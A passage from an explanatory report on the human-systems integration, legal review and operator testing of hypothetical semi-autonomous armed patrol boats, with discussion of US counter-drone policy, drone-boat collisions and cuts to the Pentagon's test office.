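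Another objection is that ethicists disagree about first principles, so their advice depends on who is hired. Participants in the Canberra workshop noticed that existing lists of AI principles can contradict each other, and their report offers questions instead of another list. The disagreement matters little for most of the boats' design, because an ethicist who counts lives and one who cares most about duties will both want the officer to have a clear picture and time to study it. They will disagree about a gun that fires by itself and makes fewer mistakes than the officer. No procedure will resolve that, but they can tell the program manager what each choice would commit the navy to.

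Program managers are likely to object most to delay. Roberson and colleagues concede that responsible innovation can take a lot of a company's time and money. The lawyer's work needn't take many hours. Half a day a week on the boats for two years comes to about 52 working days. Waiting for her answers does more damage, since a question that takes her ten working days to answer can hold up a full two-week software release. A fixed weekly meeting would help, as would an agreed list of changes that can go ahead without her.

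### The ten-day legal review

The US counter-drone memo of September 2026 addresses delay at the other end of the process. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, an official release reproduced by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, states that legal reviews should finish "generally within 10 days after receipt of necessary information." This approach could spread to weapons such as the armed boat.

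Officials face some pressure not to delay or reject requests. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reports that they must treat delay as an operational risk. According to ExecutiveGov, any rejected request needs a signed explanation, and a requester who gets no answer within 30 days must notify the defense secretary's front office. Under the corrected November memo, officials are to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", Vincent later reported.

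Delay can lead to deaths when drones threaten a base, and it is reasonable to make officials give reasons. But none of these accounts mentions a signed explanation for an approval, so an official with an incomplete file and some doubts has less paperwork if he approves. The patrol-boat team should ask for reasons for both approvals and refusals.

Early legal advice could make the ten-day deadline easier to meet. Lawyers who have followed a design from the concept stage can check the file against what they already know, while lawyers new to it would have to learn about the weapon in the same ten days.

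If the reviewer decides what information is "necessary", the review period doesn't start until the file is complete, but a program office with that power could start it by submitting very little. For the invented boats, the two could agree on the file's contents while they write the requirements. The file might include the table of modes, error rates in different light and sea conditions, what the officer sees before firing, what the boat does without a link, and every change since the last review.

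The memo also saves time by having the services reuse earlier reviews. They may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and they must share completed legal reviews. This makes sense for identical equipment, but with graduated autonomy the "configuration" has to include the modes, because a boat looks the same after it gains an automatic firing mode.

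ExecutiveGov reports that, under one of the memo's principles, delivering a system counts as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right people, permissions and training in place. This principle supports the wider case for human-systems integration.

### A dispute over the veto

The hypothetical patrol-boat team reaches the architecture stage with one serious disagreement. The lead engineer wants the 60-second veto mode, in which the gun fires unless the operator objects. He argues that several fast craft could attack together and the officer might not approve the shots in time.

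The human factors specialist asks for a trial before the argument continues. Sailors at a simulated console handle two craft at a time. The software labels every craft an attacker, but half are fishing boats. The boats and the results are invented.

| Result | Fires unless vetoed | Fires only if approved |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers fired on in time, out of 48 | 45 | 30 |
| Fishing boats fired on, out of 48 | 15 | 1 |

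The engineer points to the first row. An experienced operator points to the second, and adds that the local fishing fleet leaves harbor together before dawn, so two contacts at once are normal.

The specialist then asks how common attackers are. In the earlier example, the software labeled nine real attackers and 99 harmless craft as attackers. If they all arrived in pairs, as in the trial, the system would fire on about eight attackers and 31 harmless craft in veto mode, and on about six attackers and two harmless craft in approval mode. Veto mode would therefore stop roughly three more attackers but fire on 29 more harmless craft.

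The engineer replies that the navy would use the mode in battle, not on ordinary patrols. If half of all craft were attackers, the same error rates would mean almost ten extra attackers stopped for every extra harmless craft hit. His arithmetic is right, but the software can't distinguish a battle from an ordinary patrol, and a tired crew could leave the mode on after the fighting had moved elsewhere.

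The lawyer advises that under the 2023 directive the mode would need senior approval before formal development. She doesn't claim that it would be unlawful everywhere, but she couldn't support a weapon that fires on nearly a third of mislabeled fishing boats when its operator is busy. One ethicist would accept the mode if later trials showed that it saved lives overall. The other would reject it at any error rate, because people could die without anyone having decided that they should.

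The trial has answered the question of fact, and the lawyer has explained the law. The rest is up to the program manager, who signs this record:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | May the gun fire at a small craft unless the operator vetoes it? |
| Decision | No. An authorized officer must approve each shot, and the gun control will contain no timer that can fire |
| Reasons | Harm to fishing boats in the trial, the legal advice, and no reliable way to confine the mode to battle |
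| Accepted cost | The boat will stop fewer attackers, so the captain must keep the ship farther from unidentified craft |
| Further work | Engineers will make approval faster and have the boat turn away to gain time |
| Dissent | The lead engineer believes that the decision could cost the ship in a mass attack |
| Separate opinion | The second ethicist agrees with the decision but would make it whatever the trial showed |
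| Reopen if | The mission changes, a new directive appears, or faster approval still fails against three craft |

The second ethicist agrees with the result, but her entry will still matter if the software improves. Without it, an engineer with a much better classifier may read the trial results in three years and assume that there was no other obstacle.

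## Testing operators and machines together

The patrol-boat team settled its dispute over the veto mode by testing both modes with busy sailors at a console. The modes use the same camera, labeling software and gun, but they differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. The team would have missed that difference if it had tested the armed boat alone, with a technician sending the commands.

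Testing the vehicle alone can even lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose an update raises the share of small craft that the hypothetical boats detect from 95 to 99 percent, but also triples the false alarms. The operator used to identify 80 percent of detected craft correctly and in time, but the extra alarms reduce that to 70 percent. The radar test shows an improvement, yet the share of all small craft that the operator and boats together identify falls from 76 to 69 percent. The Washington research institute CNAS (2025) likewise warns that technical measures of AI-enabled systems may not correlate with operational performance.

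### Two accidents with drone boats

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix the software fault, another boat hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed. In a separate test weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

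An unnamed person told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment. After the accidents, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

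Reuters doesn't report what the operators saw on their screens or whether anyone had time to stop the second boat, so its account doesn't show that a console caused the collision. But a test with one boat in open water could not have produced the collision. The test plan for the invented boats should therefore include a boat that stalls in another's search lane, and a tow with a way for the deck crew to cut the engine themselves.

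### A night at the console

Instruction 5000.89, as excerpted in Department of Defense (2023), calls for actual operators to perform complete scenarios during developmental testing, before the formal operational tests. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, tells testers to evaluate whether users can predict the system's actions and whether they notice and react to unexpected behavior. The manual sets no pass marks. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the department's measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet mature, so each program has to choose its own.

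The operators in the trial of the hypothetical boats should be sailors who would normally get the job, including some who have just finished the course. The developer's staff know the software too well to stand in for them.

One test run might start at two in the morning, three hours into a watch that followed a normal working day. For 50 minutes the operator sees only fishing traffic and answers routine calls from the bridge. Then the link to the second boat develops a four-second delay. Ten minutes later the third boat's software wrongly labels a fast craft "fishing", and while she is studying the picture, another boat's radar fails and its software shifts new duties to her. On a different night, the testers feed one boat a false satellite position, so the chart shows it half a mile from where it is.

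The operators should know that faults may occur, but not which ones or when. The gun should be a dummy, and a safety officer should be able to stop the whole test. A particular fault can surprise each operator only once. The laboratory experiments with single and repeated failures suggest that an operator who catches one wrong label will probably check the next more carefully, so testers should report first encounters separately. They should also vary the scenarios, because sailors tell each other about the tests.

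Nobody can test every combination of conditions. Five conditions (link quality, weather, number of contacts, hours on watch and type of fault) at three levels each produce 243 combinations. Combinatorial testing, one of the methods in the Department of Defense manual, selects runs that cover the interactions between conditions. Eleven well-chosen runs can include every pair of levels from different conditions at least once, but they would miss many combinations of three. The Nogales crash resulted from a combination of three: a frozen console, a skipped checklist and a lever in the wrong position. Engineers and operators should therefore add runs for the combinations that worry them most.

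### What to measure

| Measure | Definition for the invented boats | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Seconds from the first visible sign of a problem to the operator's first response | An average may leave out problems she never noticed |
| Correct interventions | Share of machine errors that she corrects in time | She could score 100 percent by overriding everything |
| False interventions | Share of correct machine actions that she overrides | A low figure may mean that she isn't checking |
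| Workload rating | Her score on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales, such as mental demand and effort | She rates the work from memory, and people use the scales differently |
| Situation-awareness probes | Share of correct answers when testers freeze the simulation, blank the screen and ask, for example, which boats are in Patrol mode | The questions teach her what to watch |
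| Trust that follows reliability | How much more often she accepts a label unchecked when the software is reliable than when it isn't | Testers must know the software's real error rate in each condition |

If an operator notices eight of ten faults after ten seconds each and never notices the other two, her average time to notice is ten seconds, which leaves out the two misses. The result "eight of ten within 15 seconds" includes them, and testers can compare it with the time the task allows.

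Test results need to show both how many machine errors an operator corrects and how many correct actions she overrides. In a trial with 40 machine errors and 360 correct actions, one operator corrects 36 errors but overrides 90 correct actions. Another corrects 32 errors and overrides nine correct actions. The first operator may be the better choice if an error could sink a boat, but she would finish few searches.

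Trust is easier to judge from behavior than from a questionnaire. If the software's labels are right 97 percent of the time in calm weather and 75 percent in rain, an operator who accepts 80 percent of them unchecked in calm weather and 30 percent in rain has adjusted to the difference. An operator who accepts 60 percent unchecked in both conditions has not, although the two operators might both describe their trust as moderate.

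### Fifty-nine trials without a miss

Suppose the hypothetical navy wants to show that its operators miss fewer than 5 percent of attack craft. If they really missed a share p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, that chance has to be 5 percent or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

With p = 0.05, the chance of seeing no misses is 5.1 percent after 58 trials and 4.8 percent after 59. The navy therefore needs 59 trials without a miss. To claim a miss rate below 1 percent, it needs 299. Dividing 3 by the target rate gives the approximate number of trials.

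A good console can easily fail this test. If operators miss only 1 percent of attackers, they still have a 45 percent chance of missing at least one in 59 trials. The navy could instead plan 93 trials and allow one miss, which supports the same 5 percent claim and gives this console a 76 percent chance of passing. It must choose the plan beforehand, because a team that keeps adding trials until the numbers look right will be overconfident in the result.

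The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but 59 runs by one operator are not. Suppose one sailor in ten misunderstands an alert and always misses the attacker, while the others never miss. The true miss rate is 10 percent, but a test with a single operator has a 90 percent chance of showing no misses, however many runs she does. With six operators doing ten runs each, that chance is 53 percent. With 59 operators doing one run each, it is 0.2 percent.

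Differences between people are usually smaller than that. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per operator and r, from 0 to 1, measures how alike one person's results are. If r is 0.2, 60 runs by six operators count as about 21 independent runs, and a test with no misses supports only a claim that the miss rate is below about 13 percent. r has to be estimated from earlier tests, because a test with no misses can't show which operators are more likely to miss.

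Realistic trials also take longer. If an attacker appears every ten minutes, 59 trials take about ten hours, but the operators soon learn to expect one. With one attacker per four-hour watch, 59 trials take 236 hours, and 299 take almost 1,200. A program might use short runs to compare designs and save the long watches for the final version. Either way, the result applies only to conditions like those in the trial, so 59 runs without a failure at noon in calm water are weak evidence of how the system will perform on a wet night.

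### What a simulator can add

Simulation lets testers stage events that are too rare or dangerous to test at sea, such as a lost link during an attack. The Department of Defense manual recommends simulation for such conditions and requires programs to check that it represents the system and its surroundings accurately.

A simulation with real sailors at the console provides evidence about people, but one that also simulates the sailors mostly reflects the programmer's assumptions. If a computer model assumes that an operator notices every alert within 20 seconds, ten thousand runs can show whether the boats can operate with a 20-second delay, but not whether a real operator would notice the alerts that quickly. Adding those runs to the 59 with real sailors would make the result look much firmer than it is.

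Even with real sailors, a simulator on land leaves out seasickness and the fear of being rammed. The team can repeat a few ordinary scenarios aboard ship and compare the results. If operators take 9 seconds to notice a contact in the simulator and 14 at sea, the time budget should use the longer figure, and the times from simulated dangerous scenarios probably need a similar increase.

### Asking soldiers how sure the machine must be

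*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) presents US Army surveys from demonstrations, exercises and live firings between December 2023 and September 2024. In one survey, 22 soldiers stated what percentage confidence an AI would have to report before they would act. They answered separately for a person, a four-legged robot and a vehicle, and for different stages between finding a target and striking it. In a pilot survey, ten soldiers answered similar questions about acting under "weapons tight" rules, which allow fire only at targets identified as hostile, and "weapons free" rules, which allow fire at anything not identified as friendly.

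Such questions could show a designer that one confidence threshold won't suit every target or decision, but the samples are too small to set the thresholds. If answers typically varied by 25 percentage points around the average, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way with 22 soldiers and 18 points with ten. A soldier who writes "95 percent" at a table may accept much less when a vehicle is driving toward him, and a machine that reports 95 percent confidence isn't necessarily right 95 percent of the time. In a console trial, researchers can vary the reported confidence and record when people act.

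In one survey, 140 soldiers rated how far they agreed with statements about robots on the battlefield. Open questions put to 88 soldiers in a separate survey gave designers more practical guidance. These soldiers most often asked for weapons that were simple and reliable and that didn't slow the unit down. They also wanted emergency stops, a view of the system's status, and control over lethal force that wasn't burdensome. Keeping control and limiting the burden can conflict, and only a trial can show how many steps before firing are too many.

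Mezzacappa's laboratory also had crews evaluate three arrangements of roles and monitors and measured the crews' performance and workload in scenarios. It planned further work on override functions and on targeting displays with communication delays. That work would be more useful for the invented boats than any of the questionnaires, because it deals with what crews do.

### The Pentagon's test office

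The armed services run their own operational tests, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poor testing, including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The office wrote the 2024 manual. The office's 2024 summary report, quoted in a conference presentation by O'Hara (2025), listed "deficient human systems integration" and insufficient training and manuals among the common problems found in testing. The office often recommended fixing such problems before fielding.

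In May 2025, Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he wrote in a memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year.

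Counts of the office's earlier staff differ. Military Times reports 94 people, 82 of them civilians, while the 126 civilian posts mentioned earlier are authorized positions. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists a total of 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, so the office has regained some capacity. Its naval group, which would oversee boats like the invented ones, fell from 15 posts to six, then rose to eight. The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

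GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff said they had to cover more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The staff have an interest in the size of their office, and they were describing a risk rather than a known failure. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. Others told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, that it could speed up fielding but risk losing independent oversight.

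Congress responded in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the department to request enough money for the office to do its job. In August 2026 members of both armed services committees wrote to Hegseth, urging him to reverse the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also objected that all the unclassified annual reports had disappeared from the office's website by 31 July. Those reports are useful to designers as well as to Congress, because a company starting work on a new console could learn from them what had gone wrong with older ones.

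### When an update needs a new test

The 2024 manual requires program managers to set criteria for what will trigger new operational testing after a system enters service. For the hypothetical boats, the criteria could extend the contract's list of changes that reopen the task analysis:

| What has changed | Test |
|---|---|
| Code that doesn't affect screens, timing or decisions | Automated tests |
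| The wording, color or sound of an alert | A few operators perform the tasks that use it |
| When the software alerts the operator, or what it decides alone | New operator trials for every affected task |
| A mode, or what happens in one | New trials, including handovers into and out of that mode |
| Nothing in the software, but the boats face new waters, new enemy tactics or a different kind of crew | New trials in those conditions |

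The last row is easy to forget because it isn't tied to a scheduled release. The manual also calls for monitoring to detect when the data a system receives in service start to differ from its training data. On the boats, a steady rise in overrides could be an early sign.

Repeating 59 trials for each two-week release would take 1,534 trials a year, which no navy will pay for. The developer could release most code as soon as it is ready and save changes that affect the operator for two larger releases a year. An urgent safety fix would have to go out sooner, after a smaller trial and with a full one to follow.

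Testers must also make it possible to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if a problem appears. Going back is another change for the operator, who may have come to rely on an alert that the old version doesn't have. The console should therefore show which version is running and what it lacks.

The manual doesn't cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. A developer that wants to add a chat assistant to the console will have to agree with the buyer on a test method.

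### Getting reports back to the designers

Operators in service will meet faults that no trial included. The console freezes at Nogales showed that a logbook alone isn't enough. The invented console could have a button that saves the previous two minutes of screens, commands and link data. The operator would add a sentence when she had time, and a human factors specialist on the design team would have to answer her within, say, ten days. Operators will probably stop pressing the button if they never hear back, or if the navy uses the recordings to punish them for mistakes.

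The specialist can sort the reports with the same failure and error analysis that the Department of Defense standard requires during testing. She also needs the routine logs, because operators don't report problems they never noticed, and because she can't interpret ten complaints about handovers without knowing how many handovers there were. The contract has to give the developer access to those logs and pay for someone to read them.

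Central collection matters most for rare faults. If a handover screen misleads the operator once in 500 handovers, and 12 ships each make five handovers a day, the fault will occur about every eight days across the fleet but only about once in 100 days on any one ship. It will probably affect a different operator each time, and each may assume that she pressed the wrong button.
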